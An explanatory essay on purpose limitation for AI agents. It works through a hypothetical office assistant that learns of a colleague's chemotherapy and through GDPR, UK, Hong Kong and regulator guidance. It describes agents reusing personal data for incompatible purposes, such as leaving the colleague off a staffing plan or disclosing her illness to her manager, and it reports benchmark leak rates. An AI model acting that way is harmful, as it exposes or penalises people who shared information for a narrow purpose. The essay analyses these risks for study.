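# Teaching AI Agents to Use Information Only for the Purpose It Was Shared For

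## What does purpose limitation ask of an AI agent?

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that bars anyone who collects personal information for a stated purpose from using it in ways incompatible with that purpose. If a patient gives a dentist their phone number to confirm appointments, calling to sell them a holiday would be a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one the patient gave the number for. The rule developed around organisations that keep records on people, but it now also has to work for AI agents, which get information in a rather different way.

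An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking steps on its own, such as searching files, calling tools and sending messages. (A tool is any other program that the model can operate, from a calendar to a payroll database.) In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in these systems, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) describe a loop in which the model reasons about the goal, chooses an action, observes the result, and repeats until it has finished. An assistant that has to move a meeting might open the calendar, find a clash, search the user's mail for the reason and propose a new time, but the user sees only the new time. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that as agents gain autonomy, they retrieve more information that they don't return to the user, and people watch less of their work.

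An agent can encounter sensitive data in databases, files, indexed document collections, outside services, messages from other agents, and its own persistent memory, which keeps facts from one session for use in later ones. Files are a weak spot because they usually carry no access rules of their own, and the agent can read all of any file it can open. The agent comes across most of this data rather than being given it for the task.

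Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, observe that agents often hold credentials much broader than the current request requires. An organisation may let its assistant both read and export records because some jobs need both, but a user who asks for a summary of recent records has given it no reason to export anything. The ordinary security check establishes whether the credential permits a tool call, and Zhu and Wang want a further check on whether the user's request justifies it. Purpose limitation also depends on why the information was made available, which neither check establishes. A user's request may justify opening an email thread even though the person who wrote the email had a much narrower use in mind. That person is often the data subject, the person the information is about, and often has no dealings with the agent.

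### A colleague's illness

Suppose a user asks an assistant to reschedule Thursday's project meeting. The assistant searches the user's mail to find out who cannot come, and finds a message from a colleague saying she can't do Thursdays until the summer because she is having chemotherapy. It proposes Tuesday. So far the assistant has used the information as the colleague intended, because she wrote so that the user would plan around her treatment.

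Some weeks later, the same user asks the assistant to do three more things: write to the colleague's manager about the project's progress, draft a staffing plan for the coming year, and suggest who the user might send a kind note to. The assistant still has the fact, either in memory or in the mailbox.

In the letter, the assistant might explain a delay by mentioning the treatment, which would reveal it to the manager.

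The staffing plan is a harder case. The assistant might leave the colleague off the largest project because it treats her illness as a sign that she will be unavailable. The plan lists only names and dates, and its sole reader is the user, who already knew about the illness. Nobody learns anything new, but the colleague loses an assignment because of something she said in order to move a meeting. A filter that scans the assistant's output for medical information would let the plan through, and a careful human reviewer very probably would too.

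Strictly speaking, the kind note is also a secondary use, because she did not write to the user to get sympathy. But few people would object to finding her name on the list, and an assistant that left her off on data protection grounds would seem a bit obtuse. Purpose limitation can't sensibly mean that every new use is wrong. In law, a compatibility test decides whether a new purpose is close enough to the old one.

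### Access, use, disclosure and retention

The example involves four acts that a rule can govern separately. Access means obtaining the information, as when the assistant opens the thread. Use means letting the information affect what the assistant does or produces. Disclosure means passing it to someone, and retention means keeping it after the task is over. The mistake in the letter to the manager was disclosing the information, while the mistake in the staffing plan was using it. Retention made both easier, though an assistant with no memory could have found the same email again.

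American wiretap law drew much the same distinctions for telephone switchboard operators, who can hardly avoid overhearing parts of calls. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2015) discusses the provision in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*. The statute lets operators "intercept, disclose, or use" a communication in the normal course of their work, where providing the service or protecting the company's property requires it. That purpose limits each of the three acts separately. An operator who overhears news of a merger and buys shares has disclosed nothing, but has used the call for something other than connecting it. An AI agent is in roughly the same position as the operator, since it has to read information to do its job.

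An agent's use of information is harder to detect than a share purchase, which leaves a record. When an agent reads an email, the text joins everything else the model uses to work out its next step, and any of it may affect the result. The mention of chemotherapy can therefore influence the agent without a separate step that anyone could log. Use often leaves no trace, unlike access, disclosure and retention.

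Purpose limitation is easy to confuse with secrecy, data minimisation and security. Secrecy would have kept the colleague's information from being shared, but she wanted it to reach the user and the calendar. Data minimisation, the rule that no one should process more personal data than the purpose needs, is closer, but an assistant can follow either rule while breaking the other. An assistant that reads only one email to reschedule one meeting has minimised data, but it breaks purpose limitation if it then uses that email in the staffing plan. An assistant that searches ten years of correspondence to find a free day, and uses the results only for that, respects purpose limitation but processes more data than it needs. Security keeps out people who don't have permission, but the assistant and the user both had permission here, so encryption would have made no difference.

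However, the principle has a well-known weakness, which is that the collector decides what the purpose is. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has privacy guidelines that many national laws follow. Under them, collectors choose their purposes and must specify them by the time of collection. Data may then not be "disclosed, made available or otherwise used" except for those purposes or "such others as are not incompatible", unless the data subject consents or the law authorises it. This covers use as well as disclosure, as the staffing plan example requires. But Nissenbaum argues that the principle is a shell until somebody limits which purposes count as legitimate. She argues that data minimisation has the same problem, since "no more than the purpose needs" constrains little if the purpose can be anything. She quotes AT&T urging American regulators to let companies describe their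 uses in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes". The equivalent for an office assistant would be something like "to help you with your work", which would cover the meeting, the letter and the staffing plan.

The colleague did not specify a purpose in her two-line message. If the message had a purpose that binds the assistant, the assistant has to infer it from the situation, which requires some account of what people in such situations expect.

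### Contextual integrity

The most influential account of this kind is contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum (2004) set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. She wanted to explain why surveillance in public troubles people even though, on the usual view, nothing private is at stake. She argued that every social setting has its own norms about information, and that gathering or passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. As Zimmer (2005) summarised in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, the original theory had two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern what information fits a setting, and norms of distribution govern how it may be passed on.

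*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) later combines these into a single template, in which a complete privacy norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes from one party to another, such as "in confidence", "with consent", "required by law" or "sold". Nissenbaum treats control over one's own information, which is how many people think of privacy, as just one of many transmission principles. She also insists that the parties be identified by their social roles, such as doctor or manager.

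Leaving out a parameter makes a rule ambiguous. For example, "health information is sensitive" doesn't specify whether a nurse may tell a surgeon about an allergy. Nissenbaum reports that two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin support this. People responded to all five parameters, and when a description left some out, they interpreted it in different ways. The experiments studied people's expectations about how information moves, so they provide evidence about disclosure but little about use.

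Filled in for the colleague's illness, the template looks like this.

| | Email about Thursdays | Letter to the manager | Staffing plan | Kind note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The colleague | The user, through the assistant | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | The user, as a co-worker | The manager | The user, who knows already | The user, who knows already |
| Data subject | The colleague | The colleague | The colleague | The colleague |
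| Information type | Medical treatment | Medical treatment | Job assignments | A name, perhaps with the reason |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to explain an absence | Without her consent | None that the plan breaks | None that the suggestion breaks |

The letter fails both because it brings in a new recipient, who has power over the colleague's pay and prospects, and because it drops the condition under which she spoke. The table shows very little for the staffing plan.

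Much the same happens when one writes the theory out formally. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, with Nissenbaum among them, turned parts of it into temporal logic, a logic with symbols for "always", "at some earlier time" and "at some later time". Their norms are positive when they concern actions that are allowed and negative when they concern actions that are disallowed, and they can depend on what the parties have done before or must do afterwards. A negative norm for the letter, in this general style, might be:

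□ [ send(user, manager, m) ∧ contains(m, colleague, health) → ◆ consent(colleague, manager, health) ]

The formula means that at all times (□), if the user sends the manager a message m containing health information about the colleague, then at some earlier time (◆) the colleague consented to the manager's having it. Real legislation often takes this form. For example, one American health privacy rule that Nissenbaum cites allows the release of psychotherapy notes to a patient only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved it first. Barth and colleagues found that their logic could express many of the privacy notions in American statutes on health records, children's data and banking. They also showed that several important questions about compliance reduce to problems that have standard decision procedures.

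That makes the theory attractive to engineers. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) proposed translating users' privacy expectations into rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, so that a system could automatically check whether an information flow is appropriate. More recently, researchers have begun to test and train language models against the theory. Schneier highlighted two such papers in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*.

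For the staffing plan, the formula's "if" part is false because the user sends the manager nothing and the plan contains no health information. The norm therefore holds, and a program that enforced it flawlessly would approve the plan.

### Flow and use

Contextual integrity starts from social norms and applies mainly to the movement of information. Nissenbaum (2007) describes it as an account of privacy in terms of "the transfer of personal information", and the 2019 article defines flow as the passage of information from party to party. When no information passes between parties, the five parameters don't apply. Purpose limitation starts from the reason the information was collected and covers whatever anyone later does with it, including things they do alone.

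One way to stretch the theory is to treat the purpose as a transmission principle, so that the colleague's information reached the user on condition that it be used only for scheduling. This seems legitimate, since Nissenbaum places no limit on what can be a transmission principle and the formal version allows for duties that fall due later. Another way is to use the theory's emphasis on roles and count the user as one recipient when planning the meeting and a different one when planning the staffing. That is ingenious, but it fits poorly with a definition of flow as something that happens between parties.

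The more direct remedy is to add a sixth parameter for use. Anupam Datta, who worked on the formalisation, argued for this because American health and financial privacy rules constantly refer to use. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded", because a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it, even when norms would restrict or forbid the flow between the two. An agent with a memory creates a smaller version of the same problem, since the information stays in its memory while the agent's activity changes.

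Contextual integrity is sometimes stricter than purpose limitation. Suppose the assistant, when rescheduling the original meeting, had told the whole team that it was moving to Tuesday because their colleague has chemotherapy on Thursdays. She shared that information for scheduling, and the message uses it for scheduling, so purpose limitation alone gives little reason to object. Data minimisation does give one, since the team needed only the new time. The message also violates contextual integrity, because eleven people would have received medical information that she gave to one. Purpose limitation is stricter about the kind note, which is at least questionable because it serves a new purpose, even though it fits the norms of ordinary friendliness.

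The two approaches do agree about information that was inferred rather than shared. An agent with access to the calendar and the expenses system might notice that the colleague blocks out every Thursday and claims for parking at a hospital, and infer that she is ill. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from their shopping. She denies that a company's right to hold the shopping data gives it a right to know about the pregnancy. In her view, the norms for a type of information apply however someone obtained it, so an inferred illness deserves the same protection as a confided one. Purpose limitation also protects the inferred illness, because the colleague filed her parking receipts to get her money back.

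### When there is no norm to consult

All this assumes that norms exist and that people roughly agree on them. Critics doubt both assumptions, especially for new technology. In *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, Prégent (2025) identifies two points at which the theory fails. First, when a practice is so new that its setting has no norms, analysts borrow them from a setting that looks similar, as Nissenbaum did when she judged web search by the confidentiality rules of public libraries. But her own theory holds that norms get their authority from the setting where they developed, so it is unclear what authority they have elsewhere. Second, even in a familiar setting, several norms could usually apply, and the theory offers no neutral way to decide which should prevail.

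This problem is less serious for an office assistant than one might expect, at least in the case of the letter. Prégent accepts that one can judge virtual assistants working for doctors by the norms that already governed the clinic. Offices, too, have long had secretaries who read the boss's mail, and it is well understood that a secretary doesn't pass a colleague's diagnosis on to her manager. There is little or no precedent for cases like the staffing plan. A human secretary might half-remember the illness or feel uneasy about relying on it, but an agent may retain every such remark from every colleague and use any of them in any later task. Offices have not had time to develop customs about that.

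Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that if courts adopted the theory as a legal standard, its complexity would favour companies in disagreements about the norm, because they can pay for the cleverest description of the context. In this case, the colleague would say that she confided in a co-worker, while the firm that sells the assistant might say that she entered availability data into a workplace productivity system.

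A context may have no established norm, or it may have a bad one. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, worries about contextual integrity's built-in preference for established practice. If managers at a firm have always quietly passed over people who are ill, an assistant that does the same fully complies with the firm's norm.

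Nissenbaum concedes a good deal of this. She grants that it may sometimes be impossible to find an established norm to compare a new flow with, and that some norms may survive only because they suit the powerful. Part of her reply is that the theory then "fares no worse" than other accounts of privacy that depend on social norms. That is a fair philosophical point, but it is not much use to someone deciding what an assistant should do. The better part of her reply is that there was only ever a presumption in favour of established norms. Where they are missing or suspect, we can evaluate a practice directly, by its effect on the interests of the people concerned, by general moral and political values such as fairness, and by whether it helps or harms the purposes of the setting. Her standard example is medicine, which works less well for everybody when patients lie to their doctors or stay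 away because they fear their records will reach the wrong people.

That argument also applies to the staffing plan. The colleague loses a project because she is ill, which many people would call discrimination. The plan also harms the office. People tell their co-workers why they can't make Thursdays because telling them is harmless. Once they suspect that an assistant will consider the remark when it assigns work, they will stop giving reasons, and meetings will be harder to arrange. Somebody who evaluates the plan under the theory can therefore condemn it, but nothing in the five parameters shows that the plan needs evaluating.

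The drawback is that this kind of evaluation takes judgement, and judgements differ. Diamantis quotes another critic, James Rule, who thinks it unreasonable to expect conscientious analysts to "arrive at the same conclusions" from the same facts. An agent that has to respect unwritten purposes must make such judgements itself many times a day, and the people they concern will usually never find out.

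## How does data protection law decide whether a new use is allowed?

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), the EU's main law on personal data, anyone who collects personal data must do so for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The law also lists things to weigh when judging whether a new use is compatible.

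Under the GDPR, "processing" includes retrieving, consulting and using data as well as storing and disclosing it. The assistant therefore processes the colleague's email when it opens the thread, and again when it lets the email affect the staffing plan. This means the GDPR covers the plan directly, whereas contextual integrity was hard to apply to it.

The word "incompatible" is hard to interpret, and the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) explains it most fully. The Working Party was an official European advisory body on data protection. It was interpreting the directive that came before the GDPR, but the wording of the rule has hardly changed since. It read the rule as treating everything that happens to data after collection as "further processing", which has to pass a compatibility test. It also noted that lawmakers had banned incompatible uses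 instead of requiring compatible ones, and took this as a sign that they wanted to leave some room for uses nobody had thought of at the start.

The Working Party illustrates the range with a shop that delivers organic vegetable boxes. The shop needs no analysis to use a customer's address and bank details each week for delivery and payment. If it wants to send her personalised offers for its dairy products, or pass her purchase history to a new organic butcher nearby, it has to properly assess each use, and it might reach different conclusions about the two. If it secretly detects whether she uses a Windows or Apple computer and gives Windows users bigger discounts, that use is almost certainly incompatible.

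The Working Party wanted assessors to compare the new use with how people would understand the original purpose in the circumstances. It rejected a comparison with the purpose's wording because that would encourage companies to write ever broader and more legalistic statements. It also thought that phrases like "marketing purposes" or "improving users' experience" were usually too vague to count as specific. "To help you with your work" would presumably be too vague as well. This approach partly answers Nissenbaum's complaint about collectors who pick their own purposes.

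A controller that states its purpose badly, or not at all, still can't use the data however it likes. The Working Party would reconstruct the purpose from the facts and from what the data subjects could reasonably expect. It accepted that in simple situations, context and custom can make the purpose clear without much text. The colleague's email seems to be such a situation, since anyone who read it would understand that she wanted people to plan meetings around her treatment until the summer.

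### The staffing plan, factor by factor

The compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR applies when the new purpose is based on neither the data subject's consent nor a law that safeguards certain public interests. The controller must then consider, among other things, five factors: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for data subjects, and the safeguards. These are largely the four factors that the Working Party had urged lawmakers to adopt, with one split in two.

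Suppose that the user and the colleague work for a company in the EU, which provides the assistant.

The link between the purposes is the company's best argument. Both tasks concern when the colleague can work, and somebody who plans a year's staffing needs to know about absences. But she said only that she couldn't do Thursdays until the summer, and the assistant left her off the largest project of the coming year. In one of the Working Party's examples, a bus company has its drivers blow into a breathalyser before each shift and then, without telling them, uses the recorded times to check whether they arrived late. Both uses concern the start of a shift, but the Working Party called the second purpose "entirely unrelated" to the first. The staffing plan's link to the original purpose is closer than that, but not strong.

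As for context, recital 50 of the regulation refers to what data subjects reasonably expect, given their relationship with the controller. The colleague would expect her co-worker to move the meeting, and she might expect some patience about deadlines. She would be astonished if the remark counted against her weeks later, when software assigned projects. The Working Party also looks at the balance of power, which in a workplace favours the employer. The company could point out that the law required the bus drivers to take the test, whereas she volunteered the information. I doubt this would help the company much, because people tell co-workers many things they would never tell the personnel department.

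The third factor is the nature of the data, and information about chemotherapy is health data. In the Working Party's view, the more sensitive the information, the less room there is for compatible reuse. In another of its examples, a doctor gives his wife the details of patients who have just left hospital, and she sends them offers for "Get Well Quick" holidays. The Working Party thought this use was likely to be incompatible because the data was medical, the new purpose was commercial, a third party received the data, and the doctor owed his patients confidentiality. The staffing plan raises fewer concerns, since no third party is involved and a co-worker has no professional duty of secrecy. However, Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain obligations under employment law. The company would need an exception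 even if the staffing plan passed the compatibility test, and the colleague never gave explicit consent to such a use.

The consequences are bad for her because she loses a project. The Working Party specifically mentions uses that lead to exclusion or discrimination, and also counts the distress of losing control over one's information. The assistant's actions also look a lot like profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates people, for instance to predict their health or performance at work.

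The last factor is safeguards, and the company had none. It didn't tell the colleague, she had no chance to object, and nothing stopped the assistant from using the email for staffing. Good safeguards can make up for weaknesses in the other factors. The Working Party gives the example of a tour operator who wanted to put rather intimate photos of his customers on his website two years after a trek. He asked each of them and used only the photos of those who agreed, which made a very different purpose compatible. The Working Party also recommends "functional separation", meaning measures that prevent anyone from using data to make decisions about particular individuals. It also considers whether the controller could have reached its goal in a less harmful way. Here the user could have asked the colleague how much work she wanted next year.

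The first factor weighs slightly in the company's favor and the other four weigh against it, so the staffing plan is an incompatible use and therefore unlawful. The Working Party insisted that a controller can't make an incompatible use lawful just by finding a new legal ground for it, such as a legitimate business interest.

A slightly different plan could well be lawful, such as one that put the colleague on the largest project and scheduled none of its client visits on Thursdays until the summer. That plan is close to what she asked for, would hardly surprise her, and benefits her. The company would still need an exception for health data, but the plan would probably pass the compatibility test. A simple rule against using medical information in staffing plans would block the good plan along with the bad one, since both draw on the same email and have the same reader.

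Lawyers could disagree about some of this. The Working Party wrote its opinion partly because EU countries were applying the principle differently, and a list of factors without fixed weights can only partly resolve those differences.

### Who has to obey

The duty falls on the controller, which the GDPR defines as the person or organisation that determines the purposes and means of the processing. In the example, the controller is the company, which gave its staff the assistant for its own business. The assistant's supplier may be only a processor, which handles data on the company's behalf, but it becomes a controller if it starts using the data for its own purposes.

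*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), describes agents as means by which controllers and processors carry out processing. The model is therefore neither a controller nor a processor, and a company can't blame the assistant for the staffing plan.

Under Article 5(2), the controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. This is difficult for anyone who runs an agent, because a log may show that the assistant opened the colleague's email while drafting the plan, but not whether the email changed the plan.

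The GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". Suppose the colleague had written to the user as a friend, at a private address, and the user's own assistant later left her off the guest list for a walking holiday. The user would not have to run a compatibility test. But under recital 18, companies that provide the means for such household processing, such as the assistant's provider, remain subject to the regulation.

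This is a large gap, since private mailboxes contain some of the most intimate things people tell each other. The main limits on the agent there are the provider's design and the user's preferences. The AEPD's guidance does not cover domestic use, although it notes that compliance questions may arise there too.

### Changes in Britain and the EU

After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version of the regulation, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added to it an Article 8A, part of which took effect in June 2025 for specified purposes. The article keeps the five factors almost word for word and adds a set of new purposes that automatically count as compatible. These include purposes the data subject consents to, research, archiving in the public interest, statistics, and certain public-interest uses authorised by law. An annex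 lists further conditions, and ministers can extend the list with Parliament's approval.

None of these would cover the staffing plan, which would still fail under the five factors. But one item on the list is useful for agents, because processing to check or demonstrate compliance with the data protection principles counts as compatible. A company that searched its assistant's records to see whether the assistant had misused the email would therefore pass the compatibility test.

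Article 8A is stricter about data that a controller collected on the basis of consent. If the colleague had signed a form allowing her employer to record her treatment for scheduling, the employer would generally have to ask her again before using that information for anything else. There are exceptions for checking compliance, and for some public-interest uses where the controller can't reasonably be expected to get consent.

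In the EU, the law may change. The European Commission has proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and member states agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and make AI training easier, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy.

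People disagree about how much this would weaken the law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) quotes the Irish minister Helen McEntee as saying that the agreement maintains "high standards for data privacy". Rudl argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the member states want to make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy.

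An earlier compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) would confirm that controllers can reuse data for research, archiving and statistics without going through the Article 6(4) test, as long as they have suitable safeguards. The GDPR already treats such reuse favourably. The change would not cover an office assistant that assigns projects, because that is not one of these purposes.

### Employers' addresses on loan forms

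Hong Kong has a simpler test, which some recent cases illustrate. *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), from Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, describes complaints by three employers of foreign domestic helpers. The helpers had applied for loans and given the lenders their employers' names, home addresses and telephone numbers without asking. One had applied to four lenders. When the helpers fell behind on their repayments, lenders messaged and called two of the employers about the debts, and one lender threatened to send a debt collector to the employer's home. The third employer found overdue notices in the mailbox.

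Hong Kong law forbids using personal data for a new purpose without the data subject's express and voluntary consent. A purpose is new if it is neither the original one nor directly related to it. The Privacy Commissioner found that all three helpers had broken this rule and sent them warning letters.

The helpers were in much the same position as an agent. They had every right to know the address, since they worked there, but they used it for something else. An assistant that fills in a form for its user could do the same with any name and number in the user's contacts.

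But the two cases differ in two ways. The helpers disclosed the data to lenders, and the employers found out because the lenders called them, while the colleague gets no such call about the staffing plan. The regulator could also send a warning letter to each helper, whereas with an agent it would have to write to the organisation or person using it.

Hong Kong's rule would probably restrict the staffing plan too. Someone would have to decide whether assigning next year's projects is "directly related" to moving a meeting. If it isn't, the company needs the colleague's consent, even if its safeguards are good or the consequences are mild. This makes the rule easier to apply than the European test, but more likely to block harmless reuse such as the kind note.

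### What regulators say about agents

The PCPD announced those cases on 25 August 2026, together with its guidance on agents, *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI*. The PCPD (2026) points out that agents are not legal persons and that the organisations using them remain accountable. It warns of "function creep", because agents combine personal data from many sources and may use it for purposes beyond the original one. It tells organisations to clearly define the purposes for which an agent may process data, limit which systems it can access for each purpose, and decide when a human must intervene. It also tells them to log what data the agent accessed and the reasoning behind its decisions.

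Unlike the AEPD, the PCPD addresses some of its advice to individuals who use agents themselves, including the advice on new purposes.

It also calls for people to have the final say over decisions that may significantly affect somebody. Those decisions arguably include the staffing plan, though human review would work much better if the reviewer could see which messages the assistant had relied on.

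Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* in January 2026. The new risks it lists include organisations setting purposes too broadly so that they cover open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. The ICO is also concerned about agents that process more data than they need, and agents that use or infer sensitive data without anyone intending it. The staffing plan could involve all three risks. The ICO stresses that a system's design affects how the law applies to it. Its examples of poor design include agents with no clear purpose and agents connected to databases they don't need.

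The AEPD takes a similar position and recommends, among other measures, dividing an agent's memory into compartments. These regulators are mostly warning about what agents could do, given how they work. They give no figures for how often agents put data to an incompatible use.

### When the provider reuses the data

The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the EU, published the most recent statement, *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), on 4 December. Several companies had planned to train their models on data extracted from private message services through agents or similar tools, but they promised not to after discussions with the regulator. The commission says that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, and it threatens further action if necessary.

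It raises a point that also applies beyond training. When somebody connects an agent to their messages, the people who write to them probably don't know the agent exists. The colleague, for example, could hardly object to her email being used by software she had never heard of.

Still, the statement covers what the provider does with the data, not what the agent may do with it. If the provider copies the colleague's email into a training set, the provider has chosen a new purpose and is responsible for it. If the assistant uses the email in the staffing plan, the company that employs both the colleague and the user is responsible, and the provider may never see the email. A provider could fully keep its promise to the regulator while its assistant drew up plans like this one for every customer. The remedies also differ, because the provider can leave private messages out of its training data,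 but the agent has to read them to do its work.

The two kinds of reuse can overlap. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) lists, among other risks, that data a user provided in one application appears in another, for instance because the provider used it to fine-tune a model that several products share. Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An agent built on that model might then reuse information it never read during any task.

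Some scholars think the law's limits on how data may be used should also apply to models trained on that data. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine a university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric illness from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteered the recordings to improve treatment, and the researchers anonymized them. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which uses it on people who call its telephone line. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the GDPR does not cover the sale, because neither an anonymous dataset nor a model trained on it normally counts as personal data. The regulation applies again when the insurer uses the model on a caller, but by then a caller who wants insurance has little choice but to consent.

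One proposal contains two rules. The first would let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. The second would require anyone who trains a model on a dataset to prove what the dataset was originally for and keep to that purpose, even if the data is anonymous. Developers of models with dangerous secondary uses would also have to register them with a supervisory authority.

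One detail of their example closely resembles the staffing plan. They note that the insurer might build the psychiatric model into a larger risk calculation, so that the predicted illness never appears in the output and nobody stores it. They are right to see this as no less serious, because the person pays the higher premium whether or not the insurer's file records the reason.

The proposal suits a model with one clear use, such as diagnosis, but is much harder to apply to the general-purpose language models that agents run on. People wrote the training text for those models for many different reasons, and under a strict reading of the first rule hardly anyone could use such a model for anything. The proposal also wouldn't cover the staffing plan, because the assistant read about the illness in the mailbox rather than learning about it in training. It would matter more if the company fine-tuned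 its assistant on years of office email, since people's reasons for writing those emails would then restrict how the company could use the model.

### Can a general-purpose agent have a specific purpose?

The ICO's *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* reports that developers and some law firms responding to its 2024 consultation on generative AI found it hard to be explicit about purposes when they couldn't know what people would later do with a model. Civil society groups and creative businesses said "developing a model" was far too broad a purpose. Some civil society groups went further and said no developer could define a specific purpose at that stage.

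If they are right, agents might be even harder to reconcile with purpose limitation. A general-purpose assistant may read a message today and receive the task that makes the message useful next month. The controller is supposed to specify its purposes by the time it collects the data, but it can't specify a task that nobody has thought of yet. It can choose a purpose so broad that it excludes nothing, or give up much of what makes the assistant attractive. Data mining also looks for uses that nobody foresaw, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier note that most earlier writing on it concluded that it was incompatible with purpose limitation.

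The usual reply is that purposes belong to tasks rather than to the agent, just as each of a secretary's many tasks can have its own purpose. The ICO already treats developing a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, and the AEPD notes that one agent can serve several different processing activities.

Webber's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* explains how a company might put this into practice. The company would write rules on what data an agent can reach, which outside services it may call and when a human must approve. An agent handling a support request might see only the customer's contact details and the recent transactions related to the request. An agent choosing suppliers might get a risk score instead of entire litigation files. Access would end with the task, and if the company had to keep the data longer, it would record why and set a limit such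 as 30 days.

This is a good answer to the charge that agents can't have specific purposes, but a weaker answer to the problem of reuse. "Draft a staffing plan for the coming year" is a specific, explicit and legitimate purpose, yet using the colleague's email for it was still incompatible with the reason she wrote the email. The compatibility test compares the purpose of the new task with the purpose for which the data was originally shared, and specifying the task supplies only the first. The colleague's purpose was clear enough when she wrote to the user, but neither the mailbox nor the assistant's memory necessarily records it in a form that the assistant can check during a later task.

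Strict access rules can avoid this problem by keeping the assistant out of the mailbox whenever it plans staffing. That would rule out the bad plan, but also the considerate one that kept her Thursdays free. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much an office gains from an assistant that knows such things. For health data, many companies would be wise to accept it.

Otherwise, the GDPR requires the controller to compare the purposes each time. Article 6(4) reads as though the controller will consider each new use before it begins. That is feasible when a supermarket wants to use its loyalty card data in a new way. But an AI assistant may draw on dozens of messages from different people in an afternoon, and no company will have people review each use. In practice, the company will have to write rules in advance for whole classes of data and tasks, or leave some of the comparison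 to the model and take responsibility for the mistakes.

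## How often do agents pass information to the wrong recipient?

In tests designed to provoke the mistake, leading models of 2026 disclosed something they shouldn't have in anywhere from one in seven tasks to nearly all of them, depending on the model and the test. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but we can't tell from these tests how much lower. All of this evidence is about disclosure, as in the letter that told the manager about the colleague's chemotherapy.

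### How a disclosure test works

A test based on that letter would begin with the user asking the assistant to write to the manager about a late project. The tester then supplies tool results, as if the assistant had already searched the mailbox and the project files. These include the facts the letter needs, such as the new delivery date, with the message about chemotherapy close by. The model under test writes the letter. A judge, usually another language model, then checks whether a reader could learn any of a listed set of sensitive facts from it.

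The leak rate is the share of responses that disclose something they should not have. Some tests also list the facts the task required, which gives an omission rate, the share of responses that leave out at least one of those facts. The tests involve no attacker, such as someone who hides instructions in an email to trick the agent, and the user never asks for anything improper.

Like a filter that scans for medical information, such a test would let the staffing plan through.

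### What models answer and what they write

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, called ConfAIde. Its hardest part uses 20 invented meeting transcripts. In each, three people discuss something about a fourth, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and agree to keep it from her. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. She then joins the meeting, and afterwards the model writes either a summary for everyone who attended or a list of action items for her. GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although both had instructions to protect privacy.

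An easier part of ConfAIde does vary the purpose. Models rate how acceptable people would find statements such as one about a doctor who collects health information to treat a patient. The statements vary in the information, who collects it and how it is used. This comes closer to testing purpose limitation, but it only measures how a model rates a use.

A model's opinions about privacy are a poor guide to what it does. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 493 short descriptions of privacy violations from American regulations, research on vulnerable groups, and crowdworkers. Each description fills in the five parameters of contextual integrity. GPT-4 expanded each one into a story and then into a simulated sequence of tool results that stops just before the final message. In one example, John wants help with an email to his manager, and his calendar shows a lunch with a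 recruiter.

GPT-4 correctly answered 97.57% of questions about whether it was acceptable to share the information, but it leaked the information in 26.37% of cases when it had to write the message. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8% of the questions correctly and leaked in 38.34% of cases. Prompting the models to preserve privacy barely helped, and GPT-4 still leaked in 24.54% of cases. Some models even mentioned privacy in their reasoning and then leaked anyway. Models probably do better on the questions because each one identifies the sensitive fact, whereas an agent writing an email has to pick it out from everything else it has read.

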